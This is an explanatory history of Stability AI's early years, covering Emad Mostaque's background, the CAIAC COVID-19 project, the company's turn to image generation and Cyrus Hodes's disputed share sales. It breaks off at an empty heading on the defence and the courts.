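# How Stability AI began: Emad Mostaque's company from 2019 to the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022

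## Who was Emad Mostaque, and when was Stability AI founded?

Stability AI is a London company that paid for the training of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. From August 2022, anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, and run or alter it on their own machines. The chief executive at the time was Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager. He had started the company with Cyrus Hodes, an AI policy adviser, and their first plans were for governments rather than artists.

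Several people who claim a part in the company's success give different accounts of its beginnings. In *Complaint*, which opened his lawsuit against Mostaque and the company, Hodes (2023) alleges that Mostaque deceived him into selling a 15% stake for $100. Björn Ommer, the German professor who led the research behind Stable Diffusion, told Forbes that Stability AI "jumped on this wagon only later on" (PetaPixel, *So Many Things Don’t Add Up*, 2023). Mostaque answered that the company had repeatedly and publicly called itself a collaborator on the first release. He and the company also dispute Hodes's allegations, according to *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024). Mostaque resigned in March 2024, and Stability AI (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had raised $76 million under new management.

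### Oxford and the hedge funds

Mostaque studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford and then spent about thirteen years in finance. An author biography on the audiobook app ElevenReader says he was a hedge-fund manager for all thirteen, focusing on global strategy and technology. Journalists have written that he traded crude oil and advised governments on the Middle East and Islamic extremism. Metz and Bergen, who covered the company for Bloomberg, also mention crypto projects. In January 2015, The Wall Street Journal published his commentary on the spread of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group.

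Some of what Mostaque reportedly said about these years is hard to believe. Several people told Bloomberg in 2023 that he had claimed to have been a secret agent for the British government. When the reporters asked him about his resignation the following year, he texted that he had "returned to being a secret agent" and added a shushing emoji.

Forbes published the most detailed challenge to Mostaque's biography on 4 June 2023. Its reporters interviewed more than 30 people, including employees, and drew on documents that included pitch decks Mostaque had shown to investors. The decks listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners. Three of the four told Forbes they had no record of a partnership, and UNESCO knew only of a COVID-19 data initiative from the company's early days. PetaPixel found that Mostaque's published rebuttal did not address this point,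 though he has said that he worked with these organisations on that initiative, known as CAIAC.

Mostaque's and Forbes's accounts of his degrees differ less than the headlines suggested. Mostaque had said that he held a bachelor's and a master's from Oxford. Forbes reported that he had no master's degree and was applying for an "Oxford MA", which the university grants to its alumni without further coursework. Mostaque replied that he had never gone to his graduation ceremony and so did "not technically have a BA or an MA". He wrote that he had paid £60 to receive both by post the next month. According to PetaPixel, Forbes did not accuse him of failing to finish the course, but by his own account he held neither of the degrees he had claimed in June 2023. The missing master's matters less than it sounds, since an Oxford MA requires no study beyond the bachelor's course. A more recent biography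 on ElevenReader credits him with a single degree in mathematics and computer science.

His record as an investor is harder to judge. In his complaint, Hodes says the Forbes article exposed that Mostaque "did not have a successful career in the hedge fund industry". Hodes is an opponent, and this claim supports his argument that Mostaque could not have paid to train an image model with his own money. Mostaque disputes Hodes's allegations. The biography on ElevenReader gives the length of his career but not his investment returns.

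### Symmitree

In 2019 Mostaque turned to Symmitree, a start-up that aimed to cut the cost of phones and internet access for poor people, and he spent about a year on it. The fullest description is MIT Solve's *Symmitree*, the start-up's own application to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that backs ventures with a social purpose. The applicants give no names, but they describe one of the five team members as a "technologist" with thirteen years' experience of investing in technology and emerging markets and an Oxford degree in mathematics and computer science, which fits Mostaque. The application dates from about mid-2019, since it places the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017 two years in the past.

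The plan centred on a rugged Android phone that Symmitree could buy for under $80. Each phone would lock to its owner's biometrics and serve as proof of identity, which many refugees lack. Families would pay nothing up front, and the women who headed them would get the phones first. The phone would have a fixed set of apps for things like banking, health care and job-hunting instead of an app store, and a "matching engine" would use AI to connect each person with suitable aid or services. Symmitree would earn a licence fee on each handset, a fee from app developers for each user and a monthly subscription. Later, outside investors would pay for the handsets and take a share of the revenue, with governments and development banks underwriting the scheme.

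The team was small for this, with four people working full time and four part time. They were starting pilots with a few hundred people and considering Kenya, Mexico and Germany as test sites. They hoped to equip a camp of 100,000 refugees within a year and improve the lives of a billion people within a decade. The applicants wrote that the main challenges were "not technological, but organizational", because the phones and software existed but they had to persuade governments, aid agencies and telephone companies to join. Mostaque's next company would begin with much the same need for official partners, and he found someone who knew them.

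### Cyrus Hodes

Hodes had come to AI through public policy. He says in the complaint that he studied in Paris, at Sciences Po and Paris II, and took a master's in public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2007. He then moved to the United Arab Emirates, worked in the defence and robotics industries, and became an adviser to the country's minister for artificial intelligence. He also founded the AI Initiative at the Kennedy School, which later became part of The Future Society, a think tank for the responsible adoption of AI. As the minister's adviser, he organised a forum on AI governance at the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. Hodes says he met Mostaque at that summit around February 2019.

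Hodes describes what followed as a mentorship. Mostaque wanted invitations to AI conferences, so Hodes arranged for him to attend meetings at the Future Investment Initiative, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund's yearly event in Riyadh, in late October 2019, and got him an invitation to speak at Davos in January 2020. Hodes alleges that Mostaque had no meaningful professional experience of AI before Stability AI, except perhaps as a tool in finance.

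He had an interest in putting it that way, because his case rests partly on the value of his own contribution. The Symmitree application slightly weakens the claim, since it shows that Mostaque's team was already planning a product with AI at its core by mid-2019, some months after the Dubai meeting. But the matching engine was still being designed, and the applicants said they would spend one of the prizes on developing it. So there is evidence that Mostaque was interested in AI and had plans for it, but much less that he had built anything with it.

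### Two corporations and two founding dates

Published founding dates for Stability AI differ by a year because there are two corporations with almost the same name. Metz and Bergen give 2019. Lightspeed's *Stability AI*, the portfolio page of a venture capital firm that invested in 2022, gives 2020. Stability AI Ltd is British, and its entry in the national register, Companies House's *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)*, gives its incorporation date as 4 November 2019. Stability AI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. Hodes says that he and Mostaque incorporated it in early October 2020 and signed a stockholders' agreement.

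Hodes dates the company's formal beginning to October 2020. He says he and Mostaque had the idea together in late 2019 or early 2020, spent much of 2020 writing a business plan and showing it to possible partners and funders, and were ready to incorporate by the third quarter. He names the British corporation as a defendant but omits its 2019 registration from this account.

But several details in his complaint fit the earlier date better. He says Stability AI was operating in March 2020 from Los Altos, California, where he then lived. He also quotes an email of 27 May 2020 in which Mostaque wrote that Stability AI was in an enviable position "thanks to Cyrus's hard work in particular". The business therefore had a name, a place of work and outside contacts months before anyone filed papers in Delaware.

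Mostaque's own account also points to 2019. In podcasts in December 2022 and January 2023, which Hodes quotes, he said that he had set out towards an image generator about two years earlier, when Stability had been going "for about thirteen months". That puts the company's start around November or December 2019, which closely matches its British registration on 4 November 2019. Counting from the Delaware incorporation would put the start of the image work in November 2021, only about a year before the podcasts.

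On this evidence, 2019 is the better date for the company, and 2020 is the date of its American corporation. Registration dates can't establish who thought of the company first. It was formed within days of the Riyadh conference where Hodes was introducing Mostaque to people, so the two may have had the idea together, or Mostaque may already have had a plan. Lightspeed names Mostaque alone as founder. Metz and Bergen call Hodes a co-founder, and Hodes says Mostaque often did too, in speech and in writing.

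Hodes received shares in the Delaware corporation. According to the complaint, Mostaque took 70% as the chief executive in charge of operations, Hodes took 15%, and the remaining 15% went to an unnamed third founder who mainly contributed some working capital. Hodes paid $100 for his million shares and owned them outright from the first day. Founders commonly pay token sums for their shares, so the price doesn't show what anyone thought the business was worth.

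By July 2023, Hodes believed that the British company wholly owned the Delaware corporation. His percentages imply that three individuals held all of the Delaware corporation's stock in October 2020. If so, its ownership must have changed between those dates.

### Oil markets and Project Ananas

The founders' early ideas for using AI varied widely but had the same intended customers. One idea was to use AI to stabilize the global oil market. Hodes got Stability AI a meeting with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, which he valued at $500 billion in his complaint. The fund declined to pursue the project.

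The other was called Project Ananas. It aimed to use AI to promote religious tolerance and counter hatred between faiths, and thereby make Middle Eastern politics more stable. Hodes secured a meeting with the UAE's Ministry of Interior in early 2020. He says that the idea was well received, but no funding followed. The meeting took place before the Delaware corporation existed, which is another sign that the company was active before October 2020.

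Hodes says that these introductions gave Mostaque and the company credibility with officials and financiers in the region, and that Stability AI could not have pitched Ananas without his own reputation and contacts. The second point is plausible, given his post in the UAE government. The subjects of the proposals, though, are close to Mostaque's earlier work, since he had traded oil and commented on Islamic extremism for years. Hodes describes the aims of both proposals but not the data or models they would have used, and it is hard to tell how far either had got beyond a pitch. The founders' next proposal, in March 2020, was CAIAC, and they did find money for it.

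## What was the COVID-19 project CAIAC, and why did it fail?

CAIAC was a plan to gather the world's knowledge about COVID-19 in one place and put it in a form officials could use. The name, pronounced "kayak", stands for Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19. Hodes says the project began in about March 2020. He and Mostaque believed that governments lacked information about the virus and were too slow to digest what they had. By 8 July, more than 35,000 scientific publications on COVID-19 had appeared, according to Axios' *A new AI tool to fight the coronavirus*. VentureBeat (2020) pointed out that many of the findings repeated or contradicted one another.

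A think tank and a university institute led the CAIAC alliance, and Stability AI was one of several companies working on the alliance's technology. Hodes and Mostaque were prominent in both CAIAC and Stability AI, which later made the two easy to confuse.

### How the platform would work

*Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19*, a first-person article on the OECD's AI policy website by one of the organisers, gives the fullest description of CAIAC. It describes CAIAC as modelled on the systematic review, which pools the existing studies of a question. Early in the pandemic, each new study of face masks seemed to contradict the last, and only a systematic review persuaded governments that masks were essential. CAIAC was meant to give officials the same kind of overview on other questions and keep it up to date.

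For each policy problem, the team would first interview experts around the world, transcribe their answers and use software to extract the main principles. It would then add any datasets or studies the experts recommended. As material built up, the system would link it into a knowledge graph, a network of connected facts and sources, and AI tools would look for gaps. Officials could browse the graph, query it or generate reports from it. In VentureBeat's example, someone working on misinformation could look up each country's published guidance and what experts had said about the problem. The organisers also hoped interviews would capture what was missing from the literature, since researchers rarely publish negative results.

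CAIAC had three initial use cases: tracing infections with mobility data, countering false information about the virus, and finding the groups worst hit by its economic and social effects. Vaccine deployment, telemedicine and the future of work would come next. In the long run, the organisers wanted to apply the method to all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

People were still doing much of the work when the article appeared. Researchers had made 13,865 annotations on 530 web pages and 146 PDFs, about twenty per document. The organisers had only begun to add language-processing software and were still talking to Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Intel about further support. The tool they cited for extracting principles was named entity recognition, which labels things like the people, places and organisations in a text but can't work out by itself what an expert is recommending.

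In his 2023 complaint, Hodes describes CAIAC as a project to use "generative AI", which produces new text or images. The early descriptions are of software for sorting and analysing documents. By the time of the complaint, an image generator had made the company valuable, and it helped Hodes's case to connect that success with the project he had worked on.

Stanford's researchers had a different and much larger product in mind. In *Connecting Policymakers to COVID-19 Data, Research, and Insights* (2020), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, deputy director Michael Sellitto described a platform for datasets from medicine, economics and the social sciences. It could eventually hold the entire medical literature on the coronavirus, as well as patients' blood-sample records and health histories. Researchers could then use machine learning to study why some patients became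 much sicker than others. But the organiser on the OECD's website wanted to pursue "knowledge and wisdom" rather than "vast lakes of data". A small team could plausibly interview experts on three topics, but a global store of medical records would have been a far bigger job.

### Who ran the alliance

According to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's launch announcement, *New Global Alliance Takes On Complex COVID-19 Data*, The Future Society and Stanford HAI created the alliance with support from UNESCO and the McGovern Foundation, a charity that funded the work. Six companies were helping with the technology: C3.ai, Stability AI, Element AI, Axis, GLG and Planet. Stanford HAI's own article does not mention Stability AI, but the organiser, writing on the OECD's website, listed it first among the project's champions, as "a GovTech US startup".

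Stability AI was one of six companies involved, but it probably did more than that suggests. In The Wall Street Journal's *Data-Driven Website Aims to Help Global Agencies Make Decisions on Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020), Sara Castellanos described Mostaque as the alliance's chief architect, and he was the one who explained the website to her. Hodes says Mostaque was responsible for operations and technology, including the source code, while Hodes found partners and money.

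Hodes spoke to Axios and VentureBeat about CAIAC as chair of the AI Initiative, by then part of The Future Society. Neither outlet mentioned that he was also building one of the companies involved. He says that in about June 2020 he secured the partnership between The Future Society, a non-profit he helped found, and Stability AI, in which he would soon own 15%.

The two men later argued over who deserved credit. Hodes quotes Mostaque as saying in August 2022 that he had "designed and led" CAIAC, and calls his claim to have been its "lead architect" false. "Architect" seems fair, given The Wall Street Journal's description at the time and Hodes's own account of who was building the platform. "Led" is harder to defend, because The Future Society and Stanford HAI led the alliance.

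### The launch

The alliance announced itself on 9 July 2020 at an online event hosted by Stanford HAI and the AI Initiative. Stanford HAI's event page, *Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19 (CAIAC)* (2020), listed speakers from UNESCO, the World Bank, the WHO and UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-innovation programme. Mostaque spoke on "Knowledge Graph Architecture", according to *Stability AI Chronicle*, from the newsletter Turing Post.

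The organisers said they would have a first version of the tool within six to eight weeks, which meant by early September. Hodes told VentureBeat that they planned to share it with UN partners that month, in time for the General Assembly, and with governments soon afterwards.

When The Wall Street Journal wrote about the project on 21 July, CAIAC had an early website that was password-protected and not yet open to the public. It drew on 80 sources, including databases from the WHO and the World Bank, and covered the three use cases with charts, interview transcripts and summaries of where experts agreed and disagreed. It also had information on dozens of contact-tracing apps. Mostaque said an AI system could eventually answer questions typed in ordinary language.

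### Tayab Waseem and the funding

Hodes says that neither founder could afford to pay for CAIAC, and that he raised about $500,000 for Stability AI. He names the McGovern Foundation and the Trinity Challenge, a coalition of universities, foundations and companies that funds protection against health emergencies, among the backers, but does not say how much each gave. He adds that the British government agreed to help pay for programmers. Hodes alleges that Mostaque spent some of the Trinity Challenge's money on personal expenses and admitted it when confronted. Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque and the company disputed his allegations.

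Hodes says that Tayab Waseem, Stability AI's chief scientific officer, helped secure the Trinity Challenge money. Waseem, a computational biologist and medical student, said he held the post from July 2020 to July 2021. He said he worked full time, meeting investors, drafting grant proposals and supervising contractors, and postponed part of medical school and his board examinations to do it. Vice's *Stability AI Co-Founder Sued CEO for 10 Percent of the Company* covers his account in detail.

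Waseem said he did this work without a salary and expected shares instead. According to his lawsuit, Mostaque offered him 5% of Stability AI, Inc., the Delaware corporation, on a Zoom call in March 2021. Waseem said he insisted on 10%, to be his immediately, and that Mostaque and Hodes agreed and confirmed it in written messages. He took leave that July to finish his training, on the understanding that he would return. He alleged that when he tried to come back, the company shut him out, denied him the shares and paid him nothing for his work, and that Mostaque ignored his emails.

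Waseem sued Mostaque and the company in federal court in Virginia on 18 May 2023. His lawyers withdrew the case the same day, before any court could test his claims. The reason for the withdrawal is unknown, and neither his lawyers nor the company immediately answered Vice's questions.

There is good evidence that Waseem had a senior role. In 2020 Stability AI's Twitter account promoted one of his talks and called him the company's chief scientific officer, and the image advertising the event also listed him as "co-founder". Waseem also cited an investor deck that listed him as one of three leaders, alongside Mostaque and Hodes. In his own complaint, Hodes also calls Waseem the chief scientific officer.

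The promise of 10% is harder to establish without the written messages. By Hodes's figures, the three original shareholders held all the stock in October 2020, so Waseem's share would have had to come from one of them or from new stock. Hodes says he still owned 15% a year later. Issuing new stock to Waseem would have reduced that percentage, so the company probably never did. This fits Waseem's complaint that he did not get his shares, but it doesn't show whether anyone promised them to him.

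### The missed deadlines

CAIAC missed its first deadline in September 2020. The Future Society later said final delivery had been due in November. The founders were still promoting the project that autumn. In September, Hodes moderated a panel at the G20 summit in Riyadh and got Mostaque a place on it. In November, they both gave a long presentation at the Paris Peace Forum.

Most public information about the following months comes from Hodes, who quotes emails and messages in his complaint. He says that partners were complaining to him by April 2021 that Mostaque was not delivering. In mid-May The Future Society sent Mostaque several emails marked "Urgent" about an overdue prototype or demonstration. On 20 May it told him that there was a "delivery crisis" and that its board was extremely worried about the project. Hodes alleges that Mostaque missed daily meetings and sometimes disappeared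 for weeks.

On 1 June Hodes warned Mostaque on WhatsApp that the Trinity Challenge was considering cancelling its contract. Hodes feared this meant the end of CAIAC and wrote that they had to find "an honorable way out" with their partners. He also said that Waseem "wants out", which makes Waseem's departure sound less amicable than the leave of absence Waseem described. But Waseem could have been unhappy with the project and still have planned to return after medical school.

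Mostaque handed over some version of the project in mid-July, but Hodes says it lacked a working website. On 28 July The Future Society ended its agreement with Stability AI, citing "repeated failure to deliver". In its email, The Future Society wrote that Stability AI had not delivered even a prototype seven months after the November deadline. It also complained of poor communication and a lack of transparency about the finances. Hodes says that by then Stability AI could not pay its suppliers and employees, even with the money he had raised.

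The Future Society was still waiting for a prototype a year after The Wall Street Journal described an early website. The organiser wrote on the OECD's website that CAIAC was "up and running", but said in the same article that the team was still completing the platform. Most likely, the team had collected a lot of research and could show some of it on a simple site, but never finished the software that officials would use.

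Hodes had an incentive to blame Mostaque, since he was suing him. He had also helped found The Future Society, so it is not entirely independent of him. But he quotes dated emails that Mostaque received and could have challenged, and the break with The Future Society damaged Hodes's own company and reputation. Hodes says Stanford HAI also complained repeatedly about the delays. Neither Stanford HAI nor The Future Society seems to have published its own account of how the project ended.

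Mostaque gave a different explanation in a November 2022 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*. He said he had set Stability AI up properly two years earlier to do UN-backed work on COVID-19, and that it "fell into a lot of bureaucracy and other things". Hodes says that at the time, too, Mostaque blamed outside causes or denied that the project had failed.

Bureaucracy may well have slowed the work. CAIAC had two lead institutions, several funders, six companies and a changing group of UN bodies, and it was still negotiating for some of its technology after the launch. But bureaucracy doesn't explain the unanswered emails that Hodes describes, or why there was still no working website in July 2021. The original schedule was also unrealistic, and Hodes had repeated it to the press. On the available evidence, CAIAC failed because Stability AI did not finish the software. It is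 less clear whether that was mainly because of outside delays, a shortage of money or, as Hodes alleges, Mostaque's growing interest in image generation.

Stability AI's part in CAIAC was over by late 2021. In the same interview, Mostaque said that the company had "really kicked off properly literally a year ago", which would be about November 2021. The Future Society had ended its agreement a few months earlier.

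### The disputed partners

CAIAC later became evidence in the argument over Mostaque's honesty. As PetaPixel reported, Forbes found that he had listed four international organisations as partners when pitching to investors. All four had some connection with CAIAC, but some connections were much stronger than others.

| Organisation | Connection with CAIAC | What it told Forbes in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
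| UNESCO | Partner that gave access to its network of scientific experts | It knew only of the early COVID-19 project |
| WHO | Client, according to Stanford HAI; intended user, according to The Wall Street Journal | No record of a partnership with Stability AI |
| World Bank | Adviser, according to Stanford HAI, and a source of data | No record of a partnership with Stability AI |
| OECD | Hosted an organiser's article on its website; possible future collaborator | No record of a partnership with Stability AI |

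Stanford HAI announced in July 2020 that CAIAC had "already signed on some major clients", including the WHO and several national governments. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported only that the WHO intended to use the website. The WHO's chief information officer, Bernardo Mariano Jr., said he would advise the alliance. So CAIAC's organisers may have overstated the WHO's commitment before Mostaque put it in a pitch deck.

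The WHO's connection was also with the alliance. Stability AI was helping to build a tool that The Future Society and Stanford HAI were offering to the WHO, and a WHO official had agreed to give advice. The WHO could therefore truthfully say that it had no record of a partnership with Stability AI, even though it had dealt with CAIAC. An investor who saw the WHO on a list of the company's partners would have had no way of knowing about the institutions in between.

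Because of CAIAC, Mostaque could reasonably say that he had worked with UNESCO, and he had some basis for saying the same of the WHO and the World Bank. The connection to the OECD was the weakest. The organisers hoped to work with it on later use cases and had assessed their project against its published AI principles, which did not require its involvement. If Mostaque was still showing investors this list in 2022, even the indirect connections were out of date, because The Future Society had ended its agreement with Stability AI the summer before.

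## How did Stability AI turn from policy data to image generation?

In podcasts from December 2022 and January 2023 that Hodes quotes, Mostaque said he had the idea for a text-to-image model like Stable Diffusion while he had COVID-19, which Hodes places in late 2020. His company was still supposed to be finishing CAIAC in about January 2021, when, by his account, he "built a system" for his daughter to make art with. He said it grew into an image generator.

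A great deal of money depends on when Mostaque's side project in image generation became the company's business, because Hodes sold most of his shares in October 2021. Hodes alleges that by then Mostaque had secretly turned the company towards images while telling him it would work on climate policy. Mostaque and the company dispute this.

### The chips and the first pictures

Hodes's earliest evidence of spending dates from about 11 June 2021, when Mostaque told him he was buying TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning, "to train on climate". Google rented out TPUs through its cloud service rather than selling them, so Mostaque was probably paying for time on them. Hodes alleges that the climate plan was a cover and that the chips were for an image generator. He makes this claim "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff infers without direct proof.

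The chips alone don't settle the question, because a TPU can train a climate model as well as an image model. Hodes also says Mostaque acknowledged that the chips were for training large language models, which produce text. These are a different kind of program from image generators, though an image generator may use part of one to process the prompt. Hodes treats them as the basis of an image generator.

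On 2 September 2021, Mostaque posted an AI-generated landscape on Twitter and wrote that he was working on some new models. On 28 October he posted a picture of Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, made from text prompts with "conventional neural networks (diffusion & OpenAI's CLIP model)". On 23 November he added that each image took about thirty seconds. Hodes argues that Mostaque could not have made these pictures without months of costly development over the summer, and that the Johnson portrait was an early version of Stable Diffusion.

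Mostaque's description of the method suggests a simpler explanation. In January 2021, OpenAI had published CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. It had also published diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. By that summer, programmers such as the artist Katherine Crowson were sharing free notebooks that combined the two. At each step, CLIP compared the half-finished picture with the user's words, and the program adjusted the picture to raise the score. Users didn't have to train a model, so they needed only a rented chip and time to wait for the image.

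Mostaque could therefore have made all three posts with public tools, so the claim that this was technologically impossible is wrong. That doesn't prove he did, and "new models" in the September post might mean that he was paying someone to improve the tools. The link to Stable Diffusion is also weak, because Hodes bases it on Mostaque's later remark that the first version used CLIP, which many unrelated programs also used. Björn Ommer, whose group developed the underlying method, told Forbes that as far as he knew Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it", according to PetaPixel.

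Hodes also relies on an April 2023 tweet in which Mostaque wrote that it had taken "18 months" to make models of all media types, write training code and run one of the largest public supercomputers. Hodes dates the start to February 2021, which is right only if the eighteen months ended when Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Because the tweet lists everything the company had done so far, it is more natural to count back from the tweet's own date, which gives October 2021. This fits Mostaque's remark in November 2022 that the company had properly got going a year earlier.

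On 1 October 2021, Mostaque wrote to Hodes on WhatsApp that he was pivoting the company fully to "climate", and three days later he bought most of Hodes's shares. Even if the later date is right and work on media models began only that month, he either dropped the climate plan very quickly or had other plans for the company as well.

### Compute for open groups

Stability AI entered the field mainly by paying for other people's work. Many volunteer and academic groups had the expertise to train a large model but lacked the compute (processing time on specialised chips), which Stability AI offered them. The groups it supported included EleutherAI, an online volunteer group that built open language models, and LAION, a German non-profit that published lists of images and captions for training.

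The groups stayed independent and published what they made, so both Stability AI and its competitors could use the results. Semafor's *Co-founder of Stability AI, worth billions, says he was tricked into selling* (2023) explained that the company therefore did not own the technology it funded, and hoped to earn money by charging businesses to help them use it.

This was a quick way for a small company to become important. Stability could support several projects at once without first hiring many researchers, and open release attracted users it would have had to win one by one with a closed product. The weakness was revenue. One former employee told Fortune that for a long time the company was "just giving these models away for free" and looking for income elsewhere. This approach also made it easy to confuse supporting a project with creating it, which became a problem once Mostaque was describing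 the company to investors.

### Living hand to mouth

Stability AI had very little money while it was handing out compute. Hodes alleges that by May 2022 it was out of funds and probably close to bankruptcy. A former employee described the months before the big funding round as "very hand-to-mouth" in Mathews and Garfinkle's (2024) Fortune investigation, *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*. The employee said Mostaque sought money from family, friends and "anybody who would listen to him".

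Staff worked remotely or from a London office above a fried chicken shop. Zehra Qureshi, Mostaque's wife, was one of the most important early figures. Her title from 2020 to 2023 was Head of Public Relations and Luxury Brands, but she described herself as chief operating officer. She also sat on the board. Former employees told Mathews and Garfinkle that she shaped the company's marketing and its handling of staff. Some found her difficult, but one said the company would never have got off the ground without her. Dan Jeffries, an early adviser and briefly an executive, proposed a business strategy that he says the company never used.

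One former employee said there was "literally no structure in place" even after the company had grown to about 100 people in late 2022. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for an "applied deep tech company" to have a defined business strategy so early. He also blamed a clash of cultures and some leaders he had chosen badly and then fired.

Mostaque has said that training Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 and that he paid for it himself. Hodes alleges that Mostaque used money given for CAIAC. But $600,000 is more than the roughly $500,000 Hodes says he raised in total, and Hodes also says the company could not pay its bills by the summer of 2021. CAIAC money might have paid for early experiments, but it seems unlikely to have covered a whole training run the following year.

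### Amazon: partner or supplier?

The company came to rely on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for most of its computing. Forbes reported that Mostaque had talked up the relationship and claimed an 80 percent discount. A Stability AI spokesperson told Forbes that the company had no special deal. Three former employees said AWS had threatened to cut off the company's access to GPUs, the chips it used for training, over millions of dollars in unpaid bills.

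Mostaque answered that Stability AI and AWS had a "strategic business alliance". As part of it, he wrote, AWS had built "an incredibly rare dedicated compute cluster" to Stability AI's requirements and completed it in August 2022. He attributed the unpaid bills to "some payment timing issues", partly involving credits, and said the company had resolved them all by August.

The former employee who spoke to Mathews and Garfinkle remembered the debt lasting a few weeks longer. In that account, the company paid off its backlog only when its new investors stepped in, and their deal closed on 19 September. This timing suggests that the company cleared the debt with the investors' money.

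Mostaque had some reason to call the relationship unusual, since ordinary customers don't get a large dedicated cluster. But a supplier can build to order for a big customer without becoming its partner, and threatening to disconnect the chips is how a supplier treats a customer who pays late. His claim of a discount is the hardest to defend, because his own company's spokesperson contradicted it.

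### Midjourney in the pitch decks

Forbes found a similar problem in Mostaque's pitch decks. They described Midjourney, a rival text-to-image company, as part of Stability AI's "ecosystem", and stated that Stability AI had "co-created" it and "organized" its user community. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told Forbes that Mostaque had made a "very small" financial donation and nothing more.

Mostaque replied that the companies had talks "last summer" (2022) about creating Midjourney and other products together. Stability AI then decided to build its own products. He added that his decks had always listed Midjourney as an "independent organization".

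Investors could have learned from that label that Stability AI did not own Midjourney, but not who had made it. By Mostaque's own account, there had only been talks about creating something together, so "co-created" was at best premature.

Hodes cites press reports that a leaked deck from June 2022 made the same claim about NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures, and counted millions of people as users of Stability AI's models. The reporter he quotes accused the company of "conflating Stability's compute grants with ownership of the models". This is the more serious criticism because it concerns the whole business. Investors would have valued Stability AI very differently if they believed it owned what it funded than if they understood that anyone could copy the results.

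### The $101 million round

Stability AI attracted money quickly once people could try its image generator. The company unveiled a test version in early August 2022. About ten days later, according to Mathews and Garfinkle, Malachi Price of the New York hedge fund Coatue emailed Mostaque to introduce himself. Price wrote that few companies developing large AI models were truly open-source, which was what Stability AI was offering. Mostaque's deck at the time presented the company as the "only competitor" to image models like OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

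Within another ten days, Mostaque told someone close to him that he had a term sheet, a written outline of an investment, from Coatue. In September Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed then joined as co-leader, and the round closed on 19 September at $101 million. The round valued the company at $1 billion, including the new money, up from the $100 million at which smaller investors had valued it weeks earlier.

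The company announced the round on 17 October, the day of a launch party at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Fortune called it a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, while Lightspeed lists it as a Series A, usually the next stage. The valuation was far higher than usual for either stage, as seed-stage companies were typically valued at about $12 million.

Two people told Mathews and Garfinkle that investors had more than a month for due diligence. The investors looked at revenue, the Amazon contract and Mostaque's background, talked to customers, and had their own data scientists reproduce figures.

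Hodes alleges that the negotiations began earlier, and that Mostaque was already secretly talking to venture capital firms at a $1 billion valuation by May 2022, when Hodes sold his last shares. His best evidence is a public statement by Jim O'Shaughnessy, whose firm joined the round and who later chaired the board. O'Shaughnessy said he had met Mostaque and "started due diligence" in April 2022.

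This shows that Mostaque was talking to at least one investor before the May sale. It doesn't show that anyone had offered a billion-dollar valuation, and Fortune's account makes that unlikely, because Coatue had not yet written to him and its first offer was at half that valuation. Hodes appears to have adjusted his claim in the later Delaware case, where he alleges that Mostaque was pitching in April 2022 at a $100 million valuation. That figure fits what the smaller investors paid.

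### Hodes sells his shares

Hodes asked to leave in mid-July 2021, when CAIAC was collapsing. He says he expected the company to close and feared for his reputation. He and Mostaque agreed that the company would buy his million shares for the $100 he had paid, but the contract listed Mostaque himself as the buyer. On 4 October 2021 Hodes sold him 800,000 shares for $80. Hodes says that he thought Mostaque was acting for the company, and that the British corporation, Stability AI Ltd, wired the money.

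On 21 May 2022 Mostaque emailed Hodes to ask for the other 200,000 shares. He offered $20, attached a contract and said the company was "focusing on Eleuther". Hodes took this to mean supporting a non-profit group with little prospect of profit, and signed the same day.

His million shares were 15% of the American corporation. At the valuation of September 2022, 15% of $1 billion is $150 million. That is before dilution, the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new shares. The new investors' $101 million bought about 10% of the company, which would have reduced Hodes's 15% to roughly 13.5%, or $135 million, even if no one else had received stock. The lower valuations would have made his shares worth less, but still far more than he got:

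| Valuation of the company | All of Hodes's shares (15%) | The shares he sold in May 2022 (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, from smaller investors before the round | $15 million | $3 million |
| $500 million, Coatue's first offer | $75 million | $15 million |
| $1 billion, at the close of the round | $150 million | $30 million |

The evidence about the two sales is very different. For the October 2021 sale, Hodes can show that Mostaque was interested in AI images and had bought computing time. Hodes knew about the TPUs before he sold, though he says Mostaque misled him about their purpose. He hasn't shown that the company had an image product, a plan to sell one or an investor who wanted one. The business may have been changing by then, but people could still only guess its value.

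By May 2022 the turn to image generation was well under way. On 9 May Mostaque tweeted that there was a "huge number of open AI art models coming in the next few months". O'Shaughnessy had begun his checks. Hodes also alleges that the company had signed a multimillion-dollar contract with AWS and projected profits of $100 million to $200 million. The message about EleutherAI may have been true, since the company worked by supporting open groups, but it left out what mattered most to someone selling shares.

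Hodes says he did not follow Mostaque on Twitter and would have taken the posts for a personal interest anyway, since they did not mention Stability AI. He says Mostaque used to tell him about fundraising and discussed the timing of a possible round with him in February 2021. He thinks Mostaque wanted him out before new investors arrived, because investors dislike people who no longer work at a company holding large stakes in it.

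### The defence and the courts

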